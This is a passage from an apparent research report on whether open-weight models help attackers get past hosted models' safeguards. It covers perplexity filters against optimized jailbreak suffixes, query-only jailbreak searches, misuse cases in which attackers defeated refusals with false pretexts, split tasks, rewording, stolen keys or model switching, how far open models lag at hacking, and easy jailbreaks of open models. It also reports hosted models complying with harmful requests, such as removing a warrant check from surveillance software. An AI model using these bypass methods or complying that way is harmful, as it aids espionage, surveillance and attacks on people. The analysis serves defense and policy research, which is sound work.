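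Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that customers in regulated industries objected, and that companies including Microsoft restricted their own use of the models. Anthropic had changed its policy by September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets business customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software scans it. Eligible customers got zero retention until the system was ready.

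OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's software will look for repeated probing of safeguards and coordination between accounts, without showing staff the content.

The two designs differ in who can act on an alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on enforcement. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. This works well if someone has stolen the customer's credentials, but it depends on the customer being honest, so the choice of eligible customers matters a lot. Neither announcement gives a detection rate.

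### Do optimized prompts read as nonsense?

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, which suggests an easy defense against surrogate attacks. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)]

where *x*₁ to *x*_T are the *T* tokens of the prompt and *p* is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A filter rejects prompts above some threshold.

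Such filters work against gibberish. Google's researchers tested one in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), and it did extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text. They also warned that code, web addresses and math can have high perplexity and cause false alarms.

Optimized text can be readable. *AutoDAN* (2023) used gradients to build suffixes with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal users' prompts. A filter would have had to reject more than 90% of normal prompts to get that attack's success rate below 60%. Less readable text can also get through. RAILS, the method by Nurlanov and colleagues that swaps tokens at random, still succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama 2 with a filter that rejected 5% of normal prompts.

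*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a better detector, which tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token and raises an alarm when the uncertainty stays unusually high. On Llama 2, it ranked a random attack above a random honest prompt 88% of the time, compared with 46% for perplexity, which is about the same as guessing. But the researchers chose honest prompts whose perplexity matched that of the readable attacks, so perplexity was bound to fail on this test. The new detector therefore picks up something perplexity misses, but the result doesn't show that perplexity is useless on ordinary traffic.

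Attacks that don't use a surrogate can also produce gibberish. The prefixes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a query-only attack, are jumbles of unrelated words and code fragments. But the conversations that transferred best from an open model were ordinary prose. A gibberish filter would therefore mainly stop GCG-style strings, which seldom work on recent hosted models.

### Is low visibility a surrogate's main advantage?

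A surrogate's biggest advantage is probably low visibility to the provider, since query-only attacks have matched or beaten transferred ones on success rate. The size of that advantage depends on the defense.

When refusal training is the only defense, practicing on an open-weight model keeps few queries out of the provider's records. The query-only attack by He and colleagues succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries, which is at most 24 queries per success. The conversations practiced on gpt-oss-120b needed 1.4 queries per success. The studies used different requests, but on these figures private practice saves at most about 22 queries per success, which matters only if the provider bans people after a handful of refusals.

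An attacker who practices privately on a surrogate could hide tens or hundreds of thousands of queries from the provider when targeting specialized classifiers. A surrogate would be most valuable against these classifiers, but nobody has shown that one works against them.

An experiment could settle this by attacking the same classifier with and without private practice and counting the queries and flags in each case. The accounts would need to face normal enforcement, unlike those AISI used. Providers could fill the other gaps by reporting how many flags an account typically raises before they close it and what share of known jailbreak searches they stop in time.

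## Reports of real misuse: which routes attackers have been seen to use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Most of these people lied about their purpose, split up their work, used stolen accounts or asked for things the model would do for anyone. None of the cases below shows a prompt built with an open model's gradients. In a few cases, attackers ran open models alongside a hosted model or instead of one, but did not use them to break the hosted model.

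### A state espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the best-documented case in September 2025. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as using stolen passwords.

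The attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software then broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weak points or checking a password, that looked legitimate on their own. Claude, a hosted model, did every part, whereas Jones and colleagues had split harmful tasks between a hosted model and an open one.

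Anthropic eventually noticed the attack because it went on for so long. Practicing on an open model would not have prevented detection, because it hides the search for a jailbreak but not what the attacker does with the hosted model afterwards. A hacking campaign produces far more suspicious traffic than getting a single forbidden answer.

### Cases by route

The table groups 19 cases by how the attacker got help. Most of the Claude cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Gemini cases come from the November 2025 and May 2026 editions of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. "None named" means the reporting company mentions no open model.

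| Route | Attacker | Model | What the attacker did | Open model's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pretext | Chinese state-sponsored spies | Claude | Posed as security testers and split up tasks | None named |
| False pretext | Hacking group UNC2814 | Gemini | Invented a security research project | None named |
| False pretext | Unnamed hacker | Gemini | Claimed to be in a hacking contest | None named |
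| False pretext | Makers of the Android malware PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Gave the model a harmless persona | None named |
| Splitting | Iranian malware developer | Claude | Made many harmless-looking programming requests | None named |
| Splitting | Weapons engineers in Yemen | Claude | Hid the purpose and spread work over many sessions | None named |
| Rewording | Chinese police academy student | Claude | Asked again after a refusal | None named |
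| Rewording | Seller of election manipulation tools | Claude | Agreed on milder wording after refusals | None named |
| Stolen access | French-speaking hacktivist | Claude | Used stolen API keys | None named |
| Stolen access | Associates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Claude | Used victims' API keys | None named |
| Stolen access | Russian-speaking extortionist | Claude | Took keys from an AI vendor | None named |
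| Weaker safeguards | Platform serving virologists | Claude and others | Sent sensitive prompts to more permissive models | Not stated |
| Weaker safeguards | Bird flu researcher | Claude | Used older or smaller models | None named |
| No jailbreak | Dating-app studio | Claude and others | Gave ordinary role-play instructions | Not stated |
| No jailbreak | French advertising agency | Claude | Ordered articles for fake news sites | None named |
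| No jailbreak | User tied to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT | Had it edit reports on covert operations | Not stated |
| Local model | Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Claude | Had it write surveillance software | Finished system runs on a local model |
| Local model | Chinese defense researcher | Claude | Had it write targeting software | Software connects to a self-hosted model |
| Open model only | Russian state group APT28 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Built malware that queries the model | Did all the AI work |

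### Cover stories, split tasks and second tries

The pretexts were simple. For example, one hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give details. The hacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people break into practice systems, and Gemini helped. Google reports that the hacker reused this story for several weeks, including for phishing. An attacker who succeeds on the second try has little reason to practice on an open model first.

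Attackers sometimes got past Claude's refusals by splitting up a task or hiding its purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into small web-development jobs. The resulting code included fake login pages and a program that recorded victims' keystrokes. In Yemen, a group developing guided rockets and missiles had many requests blocked but got others through by hiding what the software was for. Anthropic knows of one test firing of a rocket, which apparently failed.

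Attackers sometimes got past a refusal by continuing to prompt the model. Claude refused the Chinese police academy student's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after more prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

All of these attempts used the most basic kind of manual prompt writing. Apart from one attempt to collect training data, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards against cyberattacks.

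### Requests that needed no jailbreak

Many harmful projects consist of requests that a model has no obvious reason to refuse. The French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. It used Claude to write some of them and to slant real news stories for different audiences. The dating-app studio used Claude to play invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions resembled those for a normal companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

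Most of OpenAI's cases are of this kind. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts for fake personas, automate logins to social media and polish internal work reports. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the company banned Russian accounts in August that promoted a self-described expert community. Better jailbreaks would add little to this work.

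Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user tied to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations. A user who is refused may also turn to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example.

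### Stolen accounts and weaker models

The French-speaking hacktivist wrote a program that searched public software packages for API keys that developers had left in them by mistake. The program switched between working keys so that the hacktivist's requests blended in with the owners'. The campaign ran for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Associates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. A stolen key does not stop Claude from refusing requests, and Anthropic does not explain how either attacker got it to comply.

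A stolen key weakens account enforcement because the flags count against an honest customer and the attacker can move to another key. Bans can also be short-lived. The operator of the platform for virologists was back within days of losing its accounts in May 2026. Demand for stolen access appears strong, since the average price of AI credentials on criminal markets more than doubled this year, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026).

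This matters for open models because a surrogate's main advantage is probably that it helps attackers avoid bans, and attackers with many accounts need that help less. Operators linked to Alibaba, collecting Claude's answers as training data, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. At that pace, the 660,000 queries that Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed would take a little over five hours. But a jailbreak search would raise far more flags than data collection, so the accounts would not last as long, and few criminals have a network of that size.

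Other attackers avoided strong safeguards by changing models. Anthropic noticed the virologists' platform when a classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent such prompts to a competitor's model, and later added an automatic test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because classifiers blocked this work on stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical.

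Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, did the same when it was collecting answers about cybersecurity. It gave up on Claude Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker. FAR.AI's audit showed how much cheaper some hosted models are to break than others, and these cases suggest that attackers notice such differences.

### A query-only search outside the laboratory

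One case resembles the automated searches that researchers run. An AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning, the intermediate text that Anthropic hides partly because competitors can train their own models on it. Claude's defenses stopped the vast majority of these requests. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

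The lab wanted a trade secret rather than help with a weapon or a crime, but its method was a search that used only queries to Claude. As a company that trains models, it had the hardware and skill to run gradient attacks on open ones, yet it still experimented on Claude directly. An open model would have been a poor substitute because the protection was specific to Claude. The same problem applies to private safeguard classifiers.

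Google saw the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check attack code. A large number of queries therefore does not by itself indicate a search for jailbreaks.

### Where open models appear

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. The system runs on the intelligence service's own machines with a local language model, so banning the consultant stopped further development but not the surveillance. Anthropic does not name the local model, but it is probably open-weight, since few customers can get a closed model to install on their own hardware.

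The Chinese defense researcher similarly used Claude to help write software that ranks radars and missile sites as targets for jamming, and connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. In both cases a hosted model did the difficult engineering and a private one ran inside the product. This resembles the experiments in which researchers combined an open model with a hosted one. But the customers may have chosen local models for secrecy or reliability, and Anthropic gives no sign that either did so to get around refusals.

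APT28's malware PROMPTSTEAL relied entirely on an open model. Google found that it sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face, a website that hosts such models. The group did not need a leading closed model's abilities for this.

These three cases are evidence that open models help attackers by giving them a model that no closed provider can withdraw, but not that open models make hosted ones easier to jailbreak.

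### Shared prompts and criminal chatbots

People have traded jailbreak prompts online since soon after ChatGPT appeared, and researchers have gathered them into collections such as the one Wu and colleagues cite. These collections leave out prompts that criminals keep to themselves, and much of what they contain may come from hobbyists. They seldom show whether a prompt's author practiced on an open model. They are also dated, as Luo and Han's tests of well-known persona prompts showed, although the hackers' cover stories in Google's reports use the same basic idea with details invented for the task.

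Criminals also sell access to chatbots that are supposed to answer anything. A seller could build one on an open model with its refusals removed, or resell access to a jailbroken hosted model. Xanthorox did the second, using commercial models (Hultquist, 2026, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*), so its sellers evidently found jailbreaks reliable enough to build a business on.

Buyers often can't tell which model they are getting. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic logins. Sellers' advertisements are therefore poor evidence of which models criminals use. Finding one service that runs on commercial models also doesn't show how common such services are, particularly as a service built on a private copy of an open model would be harder to trace.

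### What the providers can and cannot see

Each company sees only the traffic that reaches its own models, a limit Anthropic acknowledged in its report on the Chinese espionage campaign. "None named" in the table therefore does not mean the attackers had no open model. They could have tested their cover story on one for weeks without leaving a trace in Anthropic's records.

A provider also reports only the attackers it catches. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had identified through automated safeguards and its own investigators. This sample probably overrepresents attackers who repeatedly triggered safeguards, compared with those who arrived with a finished prompt.

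The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers roughly 40 operations. The company picked the most notable and novel cases and says that they are not typical. Companies also have a commercial interest in showing that their newest safeguards work and that their competitors' are weaker.

Investigators can see almost none of the private use of open models. Google could trace PROMPTSTEAL's requests because they went through a public website. If the group had run Qwen2.5-Coder on its own server, investigators would have had less evidence. In another case, Google found attack code for a previously unknown software flaw and concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped write it. The clues were textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini, but could not identify it.

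### How much the absence of transfer attacks proves

Google has come closest to commenting on this directly. In February 2026, it reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups (Google, 2026), and in May it wrote that attackers had achieved no breakthrough in bypassing such models' core security logic. The May report also describes cover stories that worked, so Google can't have meant that every jailbreak failed. But its statements suggest that it had not noticed anything as unusual as a reliable optimized prompt.

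How much weight to give the absence depends on how easily a provider would recognize a transferred attack. Suppose a share *q* of misuse cases involves one, and the provider recognizes and reports it with probability *r*. The chance of finding none in *n* published cases is

*P*(none) = (1 − *qr*)^*n*

With the 19 cases in the table, this chance falls to 5% when *qr* is about 15%. If providers always recognized and reported transferred attacks, a true share above 15% would be unlikely. If they did so only one time in five, the share could be as high as 73%. The published cases are not a random sample, so these figures only illustrate how much the upper limit on the share depends on *r*.

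*r* should be fairly high for GCG's gibberish strings once an investigator reads the prompts. A working string would also be novel enough to publish, though the company might keep it quiet to avoid advertising the method. The absence of reported cases is therefore decent evidence that criminals rarely use gradient-built suffixes against hosted models, and it is consistent with the poor results of those attacks in experiments.

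For readable prompts practiced on an open model, *r* is close to zero. The conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed on gpt-oss-120b, for example, would look human-written to a provider. Threat reports also seldom reproduce prompts, and OpenAI (2025) deliberately focuses on patterns of behavior rather than single interactions. The lack of reported cases is therefore very weak evidence that attackers don't practice this way. A stronger reason to doubt that they do it often is that simple lies and split tasks have worked without it.

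The reports provide even less evidence about specialized classifiers, where practicing in private would help attackers most, because attackers mostly avoided them by using another model. If more providers adopt strong classifiers, switching models will become harder, and the methods attackers have used so far may not predict well what they do next.

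## Tests of open models: when an attacker no longer needs the closed one

Some of the attackers in those reports avoided strict safeguards by switching to another model. If that model is open, no provider can cut off their access to it. If it is also good enough for the task, they have no reason to jailbreak a hosted one.

### The substitution argument

Suppose a task requires a model of ability *A*. The best open model, with its refusals removed, has ability *O*, and the best hosted model has a higher ability, *C*. If *A* is no higher than *O*, jailbreaking the hosted model is pointless because the open one will do. If *A* is higher than *C*, neither model can help. The hosted model's safeguards therefore matter only for tasks in between:

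*O* < *A* ≤ *C*

Both limits rise as developers release better models. If open models take *L* months to match closed ones, safeguards on a new ability prevent misuse for about *L* months, after which attackers can get the same help from an open model. Jailbreaks also become less useful once an open model can produce the same outputs. For example, the open model Kimi K2.7 matched the Claude Fable 5 outputs at the center of a dispute over one jailbreak.

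In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June 2026, Uren (2026) concluded from this that it was too late to reserve hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview for well-meaning users. Anthropic had released that model only to selected security organizations because it was so good at hacking. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, also thought it was too late.

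Whether he was right depends on how large *L* is and whether the open model is cheap and easy enough to be worth using. He also assumed that one model would do the whole task. An attacker who splits the task between an open model and a hosted one needs the open model to be good enough only for the parts the hosted one refuses.

### How far behind open models are at hacking

The best measurements are for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put open models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

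The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what software does without its source code. AISI considers 18 suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

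AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and typically stalled at step 11. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan.

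Later that month, AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, a new open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten runs. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had turned off those models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison shows what an attacker would gain from a hosted model after getting past its safeguards.

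The difference was larger on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome is an exploit (an attack program built around a flaw) that lets the attacker run any code they like. The strongest closed models built such an exploit for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. Uren's conclusion was therefore premature for the most dangerous abilities, since a leading open model still lacked one of them a month after he wrote.

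The gap narrowed quickly. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the large improvements seen in April with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, found that the model could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was the first model able to do this.

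According to Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 did slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but was much worse at turning flaws into exploits. It scored 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench and completed 130 tasks against 247 in a six-hour test of attack development. An attacker who can already turn a flaw into an exploit may therefore lose nothing by using the open model, but one who needs the model to do both still has a reason to want the closed one.

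Barry's October 2026 comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is broader and uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3's score on this index matches that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

Measures of general ability mostly show a shorter lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matched each open model with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

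Epoch AI found that the general lag of open models behind closed ones has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag in months |
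|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Several | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | Several | 4–6 |
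| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | Several | 8–10 |

Part of the variation is real, because open models lag further behind closed ones on some tasks than on others. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

The difference between public and private questions is a bigger concern for the shorter estimates. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and published questions can end up in training data by accident. If this happens more with open models, public tests make them look closer to closed ones than they are.

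The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. An average of lags at release will therefore be shorter than the lag on a typical day.

Researchers also have to choose which closed models to count. Raschka left out private models, noting that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with them. Leaving them out is right for the substitution argument because outsiders can't jailbreak models they can't access.

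For hacking, four to seven months is a better guide than three months because it comes from hacking tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short general lag is a particularly poor guide because Moonshot deliberately made that model worse at hacking.

Even a lag of a few months, which AISI describes as preparation time, is valuable if defenders use it. Organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. On updated machines, GLM-5.3 could no longer exploit any of the flaws they fixed before August. So the restrictions on Mythos Preview did some good even though an open model acquired similar abilities within five months.

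### Biology and chemistry

The lag may matter more in biology, where hosted models' safeguards are strongest. FAR.AI's audit found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of four hosted models, so an open model that could answer the same questions would save an attacker a lot of work.

There is little evidence on when an open model can replace a closed one for an attacker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which concerned research with both peaceful and harmful uses. The estimate of "a few months" combines two fields and two closed models, so it is only a rough indication of the gap in biology.

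No one seems to have measured the lag between open and closed models in chemistry, and AISI warns against extending its hacking figures to other fields. The closest evidence comes from Kaunismaa and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better harmless chemical procedures than Llama 3.3 70B. Both models are now old, and the difference in their scores does not show how long the open one would take to catch up.

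Equal scores would also be weaker evidence in biology and chemistry than in hacking. Testers can run an exploit to see whether it works, but in biology and chemistry they mostly grade written answers. Two models with the same score could differ in how much they would help someone in a laboratory. The substitution argument is therefore much better supported for hacking than for biological or chemical weapons.

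### Refusals that give way within minutes

An open model can replace a closed one for an attacker only if it answers harmful requests. Developers train open models to refuse, and the training works well on plain requests. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, asked Kimi K3.1 Pro directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. When they supplied the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests. The weakness comes from how much control users have over the text the model works from, which a company can limit only when the model runs on its own servers.

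DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern in May. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. One was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

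The researchers ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, so an attacker would not have needed any hardware. DeepSeek could have blocked the old jailbreak there, but not on downloaded copies.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed on Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this result, but government testers got similar results with other open models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

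Anyone who has the weights could instead train the refusals away, but prompting is easier. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, warns that editing refusals out of a large open model can make it perform worse. Panfilov and colleagues found little loss of performance, but they tested models much smaller than Kimi K3. An attacker with a jailbreak that works on nearly every request can avoid this risk by leaving the weights unchanged.

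Given these results, refusal rates on direct requests are almost useless for judging how much an open model would help a determined attacker, though refusals still stop people who ask once and give up.

### Removing the ability instead

A model that refuses to help with hacking still has the ability to do it, and a jailbreak can unlock that ability. Moonshot tried to limit the ability itself by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still well above the 33% scored by the previous version, Kimi K3.

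Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved about four in five tasks. Moonshot reported these numbers itself. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers it unusual for a company to be this frank in a launch announcement.

Filtering has the advantage that no prompt can bring out something a model never learned, but much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training in coding and hundreds of other areas. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3's hacking ability emerged during the same late stage of training. A developer who wants a first-rate programming model can therefore probably remove only the most specialized part of its hacking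 knowledge.

Someone with the weights can also put the missing material back by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes far more money and skill than copying a jailbreak from social media, so filtering should work better than refusals against amateurs. It may only delay a well-funded group.

### What it costs to run the substitute

The largest open models need a lot of memory:

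memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, which takes 18 data-center processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that much hardware, but they can rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model. If the hosting company noticed the misuse and closed the account, which it might, the attacker could take the same jailbreak to another company that offers the same model. That is harder to do with a closed model.

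Using an open model is cheap once it is running. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not always get as far, so it is fairer to compare each pair of models only on tasks that both solved every time. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

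*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a serious attack for which an open model is already good enough. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes before users receive them. The open model GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the best models on Epoch AI's index, but an attacker with this goal would not have needed to jailbreak a better one.

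Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. For an attacker who has little money and needs the complete privacy of running a model at home, the lag is therefore closer to a year than to three months.

### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If a model completes each of *n* steps with probability *s*, independently of the others, it completes all of them with probability *s*^*n*. On the 32-step network, the most reliable closed model succeeded in seven of ten runs, which corresponds to 98.9% per step, while Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten, which corresponds to 93.1%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and ten runs are so few that Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Still, the calculation helps explain why open models look closer to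 closed ones on narrow tasks than on whole attacks.

An attacker can partly make up for an unreliable model by trying again. At those rates, Kimi K3 would need an average of ten runs per success, compared with 1.4 for the closed model. AISI's network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failed runs do the attacker no harm. On a real network, each of the nine failed break-ins would give the owner a chance to notice the attack.

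GLM-5.3 has since done better than earlier open models but is still unreliable. Irregular, an AI security company, found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Mozilla's estimate is more favorable to open models. It uses data from METR, a research organization that measures the length of task, in human working hours, that a model can complete with 50% success. For closed models this length has doubled every 5.5 months, so if open models lag by 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. On this measure, an open model is good enough for most jobs of less than about eight hours. But a 50% success rate is a low standard for an intruder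 who may get only one chance.

### Why attackers still use hosted models

Of the 19 published misuse cases compared earlier, 18 involved a hosted model. This suggests that substitution is not always easy, since attackers would otherwise have little reason to deal with hosted models' refusals. However, providers' reports are bound to underrepresent open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions one case from another source, an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which the security company Dream found open-source AI agents. This is weak evidence of substitution, because open-source agent software can run on a closed model.

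Convenience probably explains much of why attackers prefer hosted models. A hosted model needs no setup, comes with tools such as Claude Code, and is usually better at the job. An attacker who can get past its refusals with a simple lie on the second try gains little by switching to an open model.

Stronger safeguards make hosted models less convenient but don't change open ones, so attackers will probably switch to open models first in the fields that providers guard most closely. The virologists' platform turned to a competitor's model, but if all the leading providers had blocked its requests, an open model would have been the obvious next choice.

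## The Fable 5 suspension: a dispute over what a jailbreak added

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from other models. Fable 5 went offline worldwide for almost three weeks.

### From release to suspension

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

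*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

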